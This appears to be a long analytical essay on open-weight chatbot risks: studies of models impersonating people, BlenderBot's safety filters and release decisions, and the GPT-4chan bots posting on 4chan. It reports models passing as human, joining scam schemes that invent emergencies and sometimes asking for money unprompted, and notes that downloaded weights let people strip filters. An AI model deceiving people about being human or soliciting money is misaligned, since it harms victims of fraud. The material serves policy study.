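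Thoppilan and colleagues described two risks in their paper on LaMDA. People may talk to a machine without knowing it, and adversaries could use the technology "to impersonate specific individuals' conversational style" in order to damage a person's reputation, exploit their status, or spread misinformation. They wrote that adversaries "could potentially attempt" such impersonation, but did not say that LaMDA could already do it. They asked for research on the risk and on ways to reduce it.

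In the experiment closest to impersonation in "LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications", the model played Mount Everest, after an opening line in which it introduced itself as the mountain. Raters found 91 percent of its replies consistent with the role, though it sometimes referred to the mountain in the third person. The figure was already 85 percent before fine-tuning, so the ability to take on a role came mostly from learning to predict text. Someone who fine-tunes away a model's safeguards would therefore probably not remove that ability.

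A dialogue model needs general knowledge and a consistent point of view to play a mountain. To impersonate someone's daughter to her mother, it must also imitate how the daughter writes and use some facts about her life.

### Passing as human

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested whether people could tell a model from a stranger. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a model at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The 284 participants were psychology students in San Diego and paid volunteers from Prolific, an online recruitment service. They played 1,023 games.

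One of the models was the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. When Jones and Bergen instructed it to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, interrogators took it for the human in 56 percent of games, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. It fooled students in 45 percent of games and Prolific volunteers in 65 percent. When the instructions gave the model some background facts and told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human, the overall figure fell from 56 to 38 percent. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was taken for the human in 23 percent of games.

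This confirms the first half of the LaMDA warning. It is weaker evidence against open weights, because OpenAI's closed model GPT-4.5 did better with the same persona, at 73 percent. An impostor who only wanted to pass as human, and not as a particular person, would be no more convincing with the open model, although he would escape OpenAI's supervision.

The percentages may understate the danger outside the laboratory. Interrogators knew that exactly one of their two partners was a machine and were trying to identify it, while a person who gets a friendly message on a dating app usually has no human partner to compare the sender with. On the other hand, the test conversations were short, with a median of eight messages, and a romance fraud can go on for months.

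### Passing as someone the victim knows

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) recruited 114 people who each knew at least one of 12 individuals. Participants chatted by text for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person, then judged which it was. The researchers timed the models' replies to match each individual's typing speed. Some conversations began with a subject that needed no personal knowledge, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others with one that did, such as a favourite holiday.

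They gave the closed models a sample of 15 to 38 messages to imitate, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on the individual's real message history. Most versions also had a memory system that searched summaries of that history for relevant facts.

| Who or what was replying | Conversations | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with sample messages and memory | 93 | 5% |
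| o1 with sample messages and memory | 90 | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with sample messages and memory | 96 | 25% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 94 | 25% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with memory | 111 | 35% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on the full history, no memory | 93 | 42% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on the full history, with memory | 108 | 44% |
| The real person | 285 | 71% |

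The last row puts the others in context, because it shows that participants rejected even the real person in almost three of every ten conversations. They had good reason to be suspicious, since machines took part in about seven of every ten conversations and the researchers revealed the truth after each one. Given that suspicion, 44 percent is a high score for a model that runs on a home computer and cost less than $5 to fine-tune.

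This is the best evidence that open weights add to the risk of impersonation, since a small open model clearly beat the best closed one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Shi and colleagues did not fine-tune any closed model, so it mainly measures the advantage of fine-tuning over showing a model some samples. But a company that offers fine-tuning of its closed model could at least notice a customer uploading someone else's messages.

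The messages were the hardest input to obtain. Shi and colleagues used histories covering up to 11 years, with the consent of everyone in the conversations. A stranger would have to steal a phone or break into an account to get that much. Shi and colleagues stress that 500 training examples were enough to match Claude, but the model trained on 500 examples also had the memory system, which drew on the wider history. A scammer with only 500 messages would probably do worse.

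How often participants texted the person being imitated, and how much experience they had with AI, predicted whether they would spot the machine. Even close friends and relatives struggled if they rarely texted the person. The study imitated only 12 people, and most of the judges were computer science students in their early twenties. Shi and colleagues suspect that other people would be easier to fool.

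Prompted models were recognizable because they were too polished and enthusiastic, and fine-tuned ones because they changed the subject abruptly. Asking about a recent event or the other person's surroundings worked better than asking "Are you AI?", which did not work. This weakness may be temporary, although Shi and colleagues treat it as lasting. Jones and Bergen put recent news into their models' instructions, and questions about the weather were among the least useful in their games. Someone who works for an impostor, or an AI agent with a search engine, can look up both the news and the weather. A question about something private that neither party ever wrote down would be harder to answer.

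Refusal training was a poor defence too. Shi and colleagues eventually got every model they tested to take part in a scheme to obtain money, for example by inventing an emergency. Many refused a direct request, but models asked for money without being told to when their instructions included an account name for a payment app.

### Imitating a style from a few samples

An impostor who lacks a long history of someone's messages could give a strong model a few samples of that person's writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models given a handful of samples struggled to imitate the style of ordinary people. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) ran a similar test on six models that were current in January 2026.

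Gupta and Ishihara chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, gave each model three of a person's reviews, and asked for a new one about a different kind of product. They did this with two sets of reviews and two sets of instructions per person, for 2,400 texts in all. Software converted each text into a list of numbers representing its style and calculated the distance between the imitation and the originals. The average distance was 0.20 between two real reviews by the same person and 0.37 between two by different people. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the originals was below 0.26.

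Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5 percent of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5 percent. Two versions of GPT-5.2 and the open-weight DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. For every model except Gemini, the average distance exceeded that between two unrelated reviewers. Much of Gemini's success came from copying. With the simpler instructions, it reproduced 743 sentences exactly, while the reviewers repeated only 58 between their two sets of reviews. Gupta and Ishihara rightly distinguish copying from imitating style, but a swindler might not care, since a mother could well find her daughter's real stock phrases convincing.

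These low scores are consistent with the 44 percent in the chat experiment, because the models imitating the reviewers were not fine-tuned, had to sustain a style for 600 to 900 words, and were judged by a program. But Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which planned attacks with open models got imitations past authorship software in up to 78 percent of cases.

A program that compares writing styles also needs genuine samples and someone to run it, and few people run one on a text message from a relative. Such programs are more useful to investigators afterwards. In the British cases of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, which became well known in forensic linguistics, perpetrators imitated their victims' style by hand in text messages to mislead the police. Models may leave their own traces for investigators to find. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship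 traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT changed its style on request but still favoured nouns over verbs more than people do.

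## BlenderBot, 2020–2022: open weights with safety filters

Facebook published the weights of its chatbot BlenderBot in 2020, in sizes of up to 9 billion parameters, while Google kept Meena's private. BlenderBot 2 followed in 2021 and BlenderBot 3 in 2022, after the company had renamed itself Meta. Its researchers knew the models could be offensive and published safety work alongside them. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that people might object to releasing such models even for research. They argued that fixing the models' faults would require many groups to run reproducible experiments on public models.

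### Four ways to make a chatbot less offensive

BlenderBot learned to converse from 1.5 billion Reddit examples, then from smaller sets of conversations that paid workers had written to display personality, empathy and knowledge. An automatic classifier flagged 16.5 percent of a sample of Reddit users' own replies as offensive. Xu and colleagues tried several ways to make BlenderBot's replies less offensive, mostly on a 2.7-billion-parameter version.

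The first was a safety filter, which was a separate, smaller language model trained on labelled examples. The chat program runs it on both the user's message and the bot's reply. If the filter flags either one, the program drops the reply and suggests a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087 harmless ones. When one person said that old people were gross, the unfiltered BlenderBot agreed, while the filtered version suggested talking about Gary Numan.

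To train its safety filters, Facebook already had about 150,000 labelled comments from Wikipedia and 24,000 messages by crowdworkers, but none came from people talking to a bot. Xu and colleagues therefore paid workers to provoke chatbots into saying something offensive, and collected 5,784 such conversations. Many workers began by swearing, which existing filters caught easily. Open questions about sensitive subjects worked better. The bots replied offensively to about a third of the offensive messages and to 13 percent of the inoffensive ones.

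The second remedy was to clean the data before training. The researchers removed either every example that a classifier flagged or everything by authors who set off the classifier in more than 12 percent of their posts. Removing authors discarded 70 percent of the data and worked less well than removing flagged examples, because many people who are usually polite are occasionally rude. A model trained without abusive examples also does not learn how to respond to abuse, and may simply repeat it.

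The third remedy, which Xu and colleagues called "baked-in" safety, keeps abusive messages in the training data but replaces the replies to them. Where the original reply to an insult was another insult, the new reply changes the subject. The model learns to do the same, without a filter at run time. The fourth remedy is a list of blocked words, which the generation code does not select.

| Protection | Measure | Without it | With it | Stored in the weights? |
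|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Replies that people judged acceptable, under provocation | 55.0% | 94.4% | No |
| Safe replies trained in | The same | 55.0% | 78.3% | Yes |
| Cleaned training data | Replies that a classifier flagged, Reddit prompts | 15.9% | 5.8% | Yes |
| Blocked words | The same | 10.0% | 7.9% | No |

(The first three rows give the best version of each method, and the last gives the better of two word lists. Xu and colleagues tested cleaning only on small models with 400 million parameters, before the final fine-tuning, so that row does not compare directly with the others.)

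For the first two rows, three people judged each bot's reply to 180 conversations in which workers had been goading a bot. The best filter, trained partly on such conversations, left about 10 of the 180 replies unacceptable. People enjoyed talking to the filtered bot about as much as to the original, and it changed the subject in only 0.3 percent of its replies in ordinary chat. Adding a filter for topics such as politics and religion raised the acceptable share to 96.6 percent, but it also raised the rate of subject changes in ordinary chat to 4.8 percent.

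Blocking individual words achieved little because the model wrote offensive replies with permitted words. Even the best filter missed some of these replies. For example, when asked for its least favourite country, the filtered BlenderBot replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

### What a download leaves behind

These results were awkward for Facebook because the most effective protection was also the easiest to remove. Without the filter, the share of acceptable responses to provocation in the tests by Xu and colleagues falls from 94.4 to 55 percent, about the same as for DialoGPT (52.8 percent). Users can remove the list of blocked words just as easily, since it is part of the generation code.

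Training a model to give safe replies changes its weights, so the effect remains after a download. A hobbyist who runs the version of BlenderBot trained this way, without any filter, gets 78 percent acceptable replies under provocation instead of 55. This helps people who want a polite bot and don't know how to add a filter. But Xu and colleagues produced this behavior by fine-tuning, and did not test whether further fine-tuning removes it, as it can remove refusal training. Cleaning the training data has the same limit, since someone can fine-tune the model on abusive posts from a hateful forum.

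In a side experiment more relevant to deliberate misuse, the researchers trained a small model to adopt a conversational style on request. When the model was provoked, 60 percent of its replies in the "calm" style were acceptable, no better than the 62 percent with no style. The "hostile" style cut the share to 21 percent. With the same method, it was far easier to make the model worse than to make it better.

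Facebook also planned to publish the provoked conversations, which contain roughly 10,000 offensive bot replies. These could in principle train an abusive model as well as a filter. The marginal risk seems small, because hateful forums offer far more abusive text for free. People building filters, however, had no comparable set of conversations between people and bots.

### A framework for deciding on release

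In 2021 Dinan and colleagues, several of whom worked at Facebook, set out eight matters for researchers to consider before releasing a conversational model. They described two hypothetical teams, and BlenderBot closely matches the case of the team that wants to publish its weights (Case 1). That team has trained a model with several billion parameters on English conversations from the internet, and hopes other academics will reproduce and extend the work.

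| Part of the framework | What the team might do in Case 1 |
|---|---|
| Intended use | State that the release is for research, and consider that somebody may build a product on it |
| Audience | Expect English speakers who know some machine learning, in unknown numbers |
| Envisioned impact | Review what followed similar releases, and imagine how a science-fiction writer would turn the work into a dystopia |
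| Impact investigation | Measure how often the model behaves badly, and in what circumstances |
| Wider viewpoints | Consult researchers and possible users outside the institution, perhaps at a workshop |
| Policies | Consider a restrictive licence, release on request, or staged release |
| Transparency | Publish a model card, which describes the model's intended uses and can include the test results |
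| Feedback | Monitor a public page for reports of safety problems, and consider issuing a corrected version |

The framework puts the questions in a useful order, but Dinan and colleagues set no level of harm above which a team should withhold the weights. They also did not want the framework to block beneficial research except in extreme circumstances. Two teams could complete all eight parts, get the same test results, and reach opposite decisions.

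Some of the advice also suits a demo better than downloadable weights. The feedback page relies on users to report output they dislike, so it will collect reports of accidental offence. Someone who has fine-tuned the model to harass others will not report its output or install the corrected version. Dinan and colleagues conceded that the effects of publishing weights may be hard to control, although they thought the technical skill required would probably limit the audience in Case 1.

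The harms they list mainly affect the person talking to the model. It may produce offensive content unprompted, agree with a user's offensive remark, or give dangerous advice in an emergency. They named the last of these the "impostor effect", meaning that the bot responds as if it were, say, a medical expert, not that someone uses it to impersonate another person. They mention deliberate use of the weights against other people only under unintended uses.

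### Testing with 180 prompts per setting

Dinan and colleagues assembled a set of automatic tests for the fourth part of the framework, measuring harm. The main test gives a model 180 prompts in each of four settings: friendly messages from polite conversations between crowdworkers, tweets that represent ordinary internet noise, unsafe prompts made up of offensive messages, and adversarial messages from the conversations in which workers provoked bots. It then checks the model's replies with a list of offensive words, a safety classifier, and the Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity.

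| Replies flagged by at least one tool | BlenderBot 2.7B | DialoGPT | GPT-2 | Kuki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly prompts | 2.78% | 8.89% | 12.78% | 6.11% |
| Tweets | 15.00% | 13.33% | 11.11% | 9.44% |
| Unsafe prompts | 28.33% | 44.44% | 40.56% | 26.67% |
| Adversarial prompts | 23.33% | 19.44% | 36.11% | 9.44% |

(Kuki is a prize-winning chatbot that works mainly from hand-written rules.)

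On unsafe prompts, the tools flagged 80 of DialoGPT's 180 replies and 51 of BlenderBot's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This is likely because Facebook chose politer conversations for the last stage of BlenderBot's training. BlenderBot had three more flagged replies than DialoGPT on tweets and seven more on adversarial prompts, but these differences could easily be due to chance. BlenderBot was therefore less likely to answer rudeness with rudeness, but the test gives no evidence that it resisted deliberate provocation any better.

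The percentages depend on the tools as much as on the models. In one of its five flagged replies to friendly prompts, BlenderBot said it preferred whiskey to wine. The lower rates for adversarial prompts may also be misleading, because workers who provoke a bot subtly tend to get subtle replies, which the tools may miss.

A second test presented 510 insulting generalisations about social groups to see whether the models would agree. A classifier that took the preceding message into account marked 72 percent of DialoGPT's replies as offensive and 25 percent of BlenderBot's. More than half of DialoGPT's replies began by wondering why the user was "being downvoted", a phrase from Reddit, and then agreed. BlenderBot was inconsistent. It agreed that women are "usually" foolish but politely disagreed when the user wrote "I think women are foolish", so a developer who tried only the second wording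 would have thought better of the model.

### How filters err

Dinan and colleagues tested their three tools on 500 human-labelled messages from the provoked conversations. They measured recall, the share of unsafe messages that a tool catches, and precision, the share of flagged messages that are unsafe. The classifier had a recall of 49.31 percent and a precision of 70.39 percent.

Out of 1,000 unsafe replies, such a filter catches about 493 and misses 507. Since those 493 make up 70.39 percent of everything it flags, it must flag about 700 replies in all (493 ÷ 0.7039). The other 207 are safe replies that it blocks by mistake. The same calculation for the other tools gives:

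| Tool | Caught, of 1,000 unsafe | Missed | Safe messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 69 | 931 | 5 |
| Perspective API | 346 | 654 | 74 |
| Safety classifier | 493 | 507 | 207 |

A developer can move between these positions to some extent. A filter normally gives each message a score, and the developer sets the score at which the program blocks a message. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless messages. Dinan and colleagues suggest favouring recall when the aim is to keep a bot from offending, and precision when the aim is to identify abusive users, because falsely accusing someone is worse than changing the subject unnecessarily.

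The figure of 207 holds only for a similar mix of messages. The published rates imply that about 43 percent of the sample was unsafe and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16 percent of the safe messages. If unsafe replies were rare, wrong flags would far outnumber correct ones, as with the detectors for GPT-2's text. However, small talk is easier to judge than a quarrel, and the classifier flagged only 2 percent of BlenderBot's replies to friendly prompts.

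The classifier in the table dated from 2019 and was not Facebook's best. It assessed each message by itself, so it could not recognise agreement with an offensive remark. The filter trained on provoked conversations scored 80.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 48.3 for an older filter that also used the preceding messages.

Filters also wrongly flag some people more often than others. Dinan and colleagues cite research in which classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets labelled tweets by self-identified African Americans as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The word list the team used includes "twink", which gay men use among themselves. A filter like this can interrupt the people it is meant to protect and still miss half of the real abuse.

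### BlenderBot 3 moves safety back outside the weights

Meta launched BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022 as a public demo and as downloadable files. The bot could search the internet and store facts about the user for later in the conversation. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) report that they followed the framework of Dinan and colleagues to decide on the release. They also report that they varied the terms by model size, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, because they expected larger models to be easier to misuse.

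Anyone could download the versions of BlenderBot 3 with 3 and 30 billion parameters. People had to apply for the 175-billion-parameter version, and Meta accepted academics, members of government and civil-society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. Hardware was also an obstacle, since the middle size needs 56 gigabytes of GPU memory and the largest needs 384, according to ParlAI's download page, *BlenderBot 3*.

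The demo used a classifier and a list of keywords to check both sides of the conversation, and separate checks for subjects such as self-harm triggered prepared answers. Users had to be adults in the United States. They could report an offensive reply by pressing a thumbs-down button and choosing "Rude / Inappropriate" as the reason.

BlenderBot 2 had used the baked-in method. For BlenderBot 3, Meta went back to relying on a separate filter, which its tests had found to be safer without making the bot duller. That was sensible for the demo, where Meta ran the filter itself, but a step backwards for the downloads. (Later developers reversed the emphasis: OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025 have refusals trained into them.)

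Shuster and colleagues also ran the 180-prompt tests on the models without any filter, as a careless or hostile user would. The tools flagged 29.4 percent of the 3-billion-parameter model's replies to unsafe prompts and 21.7 percent of its replies to adversarial ones. The original BlenderBot's rates were 26.1 and 16.1 percent, so two years of safety research had not made the small open model measurably safer without a filter.

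The largest model did much better on friendly prompts and tweets, but under provocation the tools flagged 27.8 percent of its replies, more than for either of the smaller models. A classifier also marked 42.6 percent of its replies to insulting generalisations as offensive, against 13.9 percent for the 3-billion-parameter version and 6.5 percent for the original BlenderBot. These results give some support to Meta's decision to restrict the largest model, but weaker support for the view that the smaller ones were safe to publish, because small models can also produce insults.

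### From 0.16 to 0.11 percent

Before the launch, Meta placed a few advertisements for the demo and collected 9,197 messages from the largest model. Users flagged 0.16 percent of them, or about 15, as rude or inappropriate. The launch announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), called the live demo the most stringent safety test and reported this rate as its result.

News articles and social-media posts about the demo followed, and within three days Meta was defending it. Joelle Pineau, who managed the company's fundamental AI research, wrote on 8 August that it was "painful to see" some of the offensive replies. She argued that researchers could not build robust chatbots without public demos like this one. Users had confirmed that they were over 18, acknowledged that the bot might make untrue or offensive statements, and agreed not to provoke it on purpose. She also gave a new flag rate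 based on feedback from 25 percent of participants. It was 0.11 percent of 260,000 messages, or about 286 flags.

The lower rate does not show that the bot had improved. The first figure was based on only 15 flags, so chance alone could have produced it from a true rate anywhere between about 0.09 and 0.27 percent. The second was more precise, but three-quarters of the participants gave no feedback, and nobody can tell whether they found nothing wrong or just didn't press the button.

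Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) recall in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that the users who came through the early advertisements were much less adversarial than those who came after the publicity. Many of the later users wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Facebook, Meta and its chief executive, and they set off the filter more often.

Pineau's defence was reasonable for the demo, where Meta could see what was happening, improve the filter and close the site if necessary. But the age check, the warnings and the promise not to provoke the bot applied only on the website. They did not restrain anyone who had downloaded the 3-billion-parameter model, and Pineau's note did not cover that case.

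### BlenderBot 3x

Meta kept the demo running and used the conversations to train an improved model, BlenderBot 3x. Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from the first 15 weeks, which included about 2.8 million messages from the bot. Users had flagged 0.10 percent of the bot's messages as inappropriate, much as Pineau had reported. The researchers then had three paid raters judge each message in a sample, and the raters found 1.1 percent inappropriate. At that rate, the whole set would contain about 30,000 inappropriate messages, roughly eleven times as many as users flagged.

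Users also flagged messages that raters considered good, which made up 46 percent of those marked as inappropriate. Some of these flags reflect honest disagreement about what counts as rude, and some may be mischief. Meta had already found that a minority of "trolls" repeatedly behaved badly, and it developed ways to discount their feedback.

On labelled messages from the demo, the original filter scored 51 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 80 to 94 on standard test sets. A new version trained on the demo data scored 98. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because any unsafe reply that appeared in the demo was one the original filter had missed. Still, real users evidently provoked the bot in ways that paid workers had not.

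To train BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues used a classifier trained on the ratings to reward good replies and penalise bad ones. In a sample of harmless conversations, raters found 0.4 percent of the new model's replies inappropriate, down from 1.3 percent, and the share they considered good rose from 85.3 to 94.4 percent. In separate experiments on baked-in safety, the researchers taught the 3-billion model to change the subject after unsafe messages but not after safe ones. In the most hostile conversations, the share of its replies that a classifier considered safe rose from 64.2 to 99.6 percent. The test was partly circular, because the same classifier had picked out the unsafe examples for training, but anyone who downloaded the model would receive this kind of protection because it was part of the model itself.

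Xu and colleagues do not list weights for BlenderBot 3x among the releases, so it is unclear whether anyone who had downloaded BlenderBot 3 received the newer model. Meta did release more than 353,000 conversations, along with users' feedback and raters' judgements, so that others could train better models and filters. People who already had BlenderBot 3 could use this data to improve their copies, if they had the skill and wanted a more polite model.

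### Why flags from demo users do not measure deliberate misuse

Part of the reason is that users who set out to provoke offensive messages have little motive to report them. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if the filter had flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, which was true of about a quarter of conversations. Raters found 2.4 percent of the bot's messages inappropriate in these conversations and 0.59 percent in the others. Yet users flagged almost exactly the same share in both, about 0.10 percent. That is one flag for every 23 inappropriate messages in adversarial conversations, compared with one for every 6 in the others.

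More importantly, demo users read the replies they asked for, whereas an abuse campaign sends them to other people. If somebody had used the 3-billion-parameter model to flood a mosque's posts with insults, the operator would have been pleased with the output, and the worshippers would have had no button to flag it. The demo's flag rate would have been 0.11 percent however many people were doing this. Detecting the abuse would have required reports from the targets or from the social networks where the insults appeared.

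Both the filters and the flags would have missed impersonation. Meta's classifiers looked for offensive language, and a message from someone posing as a daughter to ask her mother for money can be polite. The classifiers were also not designed to detect a bot passing itself off as a person, which BlenderBot did even without an impostor prompting it. It had learned from human conversations, and in the 2020 tests its replies included claims to be retired, to own a dog and to have three girls at home.

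## GPT-4chan, 2022: the hosting platform decides

In June 2022, two months before Meta launched BlenderBot 3, machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on a message board known for racism. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had each decided how much of their models to release. Kilcher put no limits on his, so Hugging Face, the company hosting the files, had to decide whether to restrict it.

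### Thirty thousand posts in two days

Kilcher, who explains AI papers on YouTube, began with GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. He fine-tuned it on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, puts the training data at 134.5 million posts from three and a half years. Academics had already collected the posts and published them as a dataset. The finished model could write the next post in a thread.

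He then let one bot, and later ten, post on /pol/ without telling anyone that they were machines. They made about 30,000 posts in two 24-hour periods and accounted for a tenth of the board's traffic. The bots produced hate speech in quantity and passed as human, the two misuses that developers had feared since 2019.

The bots did not pass as human for long. Users noticed the volume of posts and started threads to work out who was behind them. Some suspected a bot and others a government agent or a whole team, while a few ruled out a bot because the replies did not read like one. The bots' empty posts settled the question. Real users often post a picture without any words, and the bots copied the missing text but could not post pictures. After Kilcher switched the bots off, users went on accusing each other of being bots.

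The clues that a bot was posting were the posting rate and the blank posts, not the prose. This fits OpenAI's 2019 advice to judge accounts as well as text. An operator who posted less often and dropped the empty replies would have left neither clue. But /pol/ was also an easy place to blend in. Kilcher described some of the posts as "somewhat incoherent", and blending in would have been harder on a forum whose members know each other.

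Andrey Kurenkov, in a detailed account for the online magazine The Gradient (2022), listed what Kilcher made public.

| Part | What Kilcher did with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Published them on Hugging Face for anyone to download |
| Code for running the model on a server | Published it |
| Hosted demo | Opened one on a website, and another through Hugging Face's "playground" |
| Code for the posting bots | Kept it back |
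| Records of the bots' exchanges with 4chan users | Offered them to AI researchers who contacted him |

Kilcher was thus more careful with the records than with the weights, although the weights were easier to misuse. After he had already run the model on a public forum, he warned in its documentation that it was very likely to produce racism, sexism and antisemitism, and strongly advised against deploying it without strict limits.

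### How Hugging Face came to block the model

Visitors to Hugging Face could download GPT-4chan with one click. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, explain that the company had no content policy for such a case and no moderation department like those at social networks. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release, and nobody had asked him to wait.

The company had to decide in public, because every model on the site has a discussion page. In a thread titled *Decision to Post*, the user KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the model make 30,000 unfiltered posts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected in the same thread to the free download. She wanted GPT-4chan to be shared under the procedure medical researchers already use for material that could hurt people. Applicants describe their project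 and sign an agreement, and for one dataset they must first pass a research ethics course.

Three days after the release, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, announced that the model would stay. He called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but thought researchers could learn from the model what such training data does. For the model to stay, Kilcher had to warn people about its faults, which he had done, and the playground had to close so that the site did not make the model easier to use.

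Closing the playground restricted the less dangerous kind of access. One commenter pointed out that the greater risk came from people with the weights, who could automatically generate and post thousands of messages, as Kilcher had just shown. Others noted that people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and asked Hugging Face to block the model at least until the company could screen applicants.

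On 7 June Hugging Face rushed out the first version of a click-through gate and applied it to GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards it disabled downloads altogether. By then the model had been downloaded more than 1,400 times.

In *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher, posting as ykilcher, asked what he could do to get the model restored. He was willing to accept warnings, registration or no hosting at all. He disliked two proposed terms: a ban on all experiments with people and a definition of misuse that depended on other websites' rules. He had a point about the definition. Hugging Face's notice on the disabled page described misuse as generating hate speech, spam or harassment "on all websites where bots are prohibited", which leaves out harassment on a site that permits bots.

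A Hugging Face employee explained in the thread that the company had weighed its support for open research, its concern about spreading racism and similar harmful content, and its wish to work with the developer. It first tried to agree on changes with Kilcher, but when time ran out, it put preventing harm ahead of open research. Staff later made the block indefinite because they could find no licence or access restriction that would ensure people used the model only for research.

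That standard is hard to meet, because screening applicants cannot guarantee what happens to a file after they download it. Meta accepted this uncertainty two months later, when it took applications for access to the largest BlenderBot 3 model. But Meta had tried to make BlenderBot polite, whereas GPT-4chan wrote hate speech without any further training, so Hugging Face had more reason to insist on a guarantee.

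In the same thread, the company admitted that Kilcher had approached it beforehand and that it should have asked him to delay. It would have been easiest to act then, before anyone had downloaded the model. The engineers built a basic gate within days once they hurried, so a short delay could have given them time to put one in place.

### Copies elsewhere

By the time of the block, several people had put the model on other sites and shared the links on Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News. A private company in California later wrote in the discussion that it was making backup copies of models that others might consider inappropriate. When Kilcher asked whether his Hugging Face page could link to another source, the staff said no, but Delangue let him keep a link to the project's own website, even if that site explained how to get the model.

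The block removed GPT-4chan from the site where most people look for models, but did little to stop anyone prepared to search. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found that models stripped of their safeguards usually remain available after the original is taken down, because other people have already republished them under separate accounts and on other sites.

A host can even prompt the copying by announcing a ban. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, gave uploaders a short notice period before it removed models of real people. Users organised on Discord to download the models and upload them again to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* documents the result. Notice is fair to uploaders who have done nothing wrong, but in this case it also gave users time to copy the models.

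### Did the model make abuse easier?

Kilcher asked his critics to name one concrete harm that GPT-4chan had caused but GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words could not have. He said he had not made abuse easier, because he had withheld the bot code, most websites require a login, and even 4chan had eventually blocked him. He conceded that the effect of more information "is never exactly zero", but doubted that it mattered here.

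Kilcher was partly right about the marginal risk. GPT-J and the 4chan posts were free to download, and the Middlebury researchers had shown in 2019 that a few manifestos were enough to teach GPT-2 an extremist vocabulary. For someone who already knew how to fine-tune a model, GPT-4chan did little more than save time.

Kurenkov was more concerned about someone who can program but has never trained a model. That person now had an outline of the method, the finished weights and the code to run them, and only needed to write the bot. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) likewise observes that anyone with a little technical knowledge of language models could download GPT-4chan and produce more of the same language. Kilcher's project had taken about three months, so the release saved such a person considerable time.

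Withholding the bot code made less difference than Kilcher suggested. Programs that post automatically are older than large language models, and he defended his prank by saying that people on /pol/ expect bots. Login requirements obstruct abusers whichever model they use, which is a reason to expect less damage overall, but a ready-made hate-speech model could still add to that damage.

Kilcher's demand for a documented case of harm was weak, because he made it three days after publishing the model. Kurenkov compared it to handing out a malware kit and saying a few days later that nobody had been harmed yet. Another researcher, Anna Rogers, argued that abuse has a cumulative effect on mental health, as passive smoking does on the body. If so, the posts would harm people even though nobody could trace the harm to a particular bot.

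The critics' evidence was thin, however. One commenter gave the demo four harmless tweets, got unacceptable replies to three, and guessed that about 20,000 of the 30,000 posts had been toxic. Three out of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 19 and 99 percent. Kurenkov inferred from the 1,400 downloads that many had not gone to researchers. That is likely after a video with 143,000 views, but a download count doesn't show what people did with the file. The best-documented harm to a named person came from people rather than the model, when Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages after criticising Kilcher. Kilcher condemned the messages.

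Kilcher's argument that existing models had the same abilities also undermined his case for publishing, because if GPT-J could do whatever GPT-4chan did, researchers did not need GPT-4chan either. Any weeks of work that the finished model saved researchers, it would also save abusers. Releasing it on request would have limited that benefit mainly to researchers. Kurenkov noted that Kilcher could have done this without Hugging Face's gated access by answering requests by email, as he had offered to do for the bots' records.

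### What researchers could learn from it

Kilcher claimed that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3, based on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, GPT-3 and GPT-J do worse than random guessing because they often pick popular wrong answers.

A model can raise such a score without learning anything. Suppose guessing would get 25 percent right and a model gets 20 percent because it repeats popular errors. Fine-tuning that makes it repeat fewer of those errors will push its answers closer to random and raise its score towards 25 percent. Kurenkov thinks this is most likely what happened, since GPT-4chan also scored below chance. By his reasoning, fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would have raised the score even more. In the version where models write their own answers, a true but irrelevant reply counts as truthful,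 so GPT-4chan may have gained points with replies that didn't answer the question.

The result exposed a weakness in the benchmark, and Delangue gave this as one reason for keeping the model online. Other researchers also wanted to run evaluations, and Kilcher wrote that many were contacting him about it. They needed access to the weights, but this did not require a public release.

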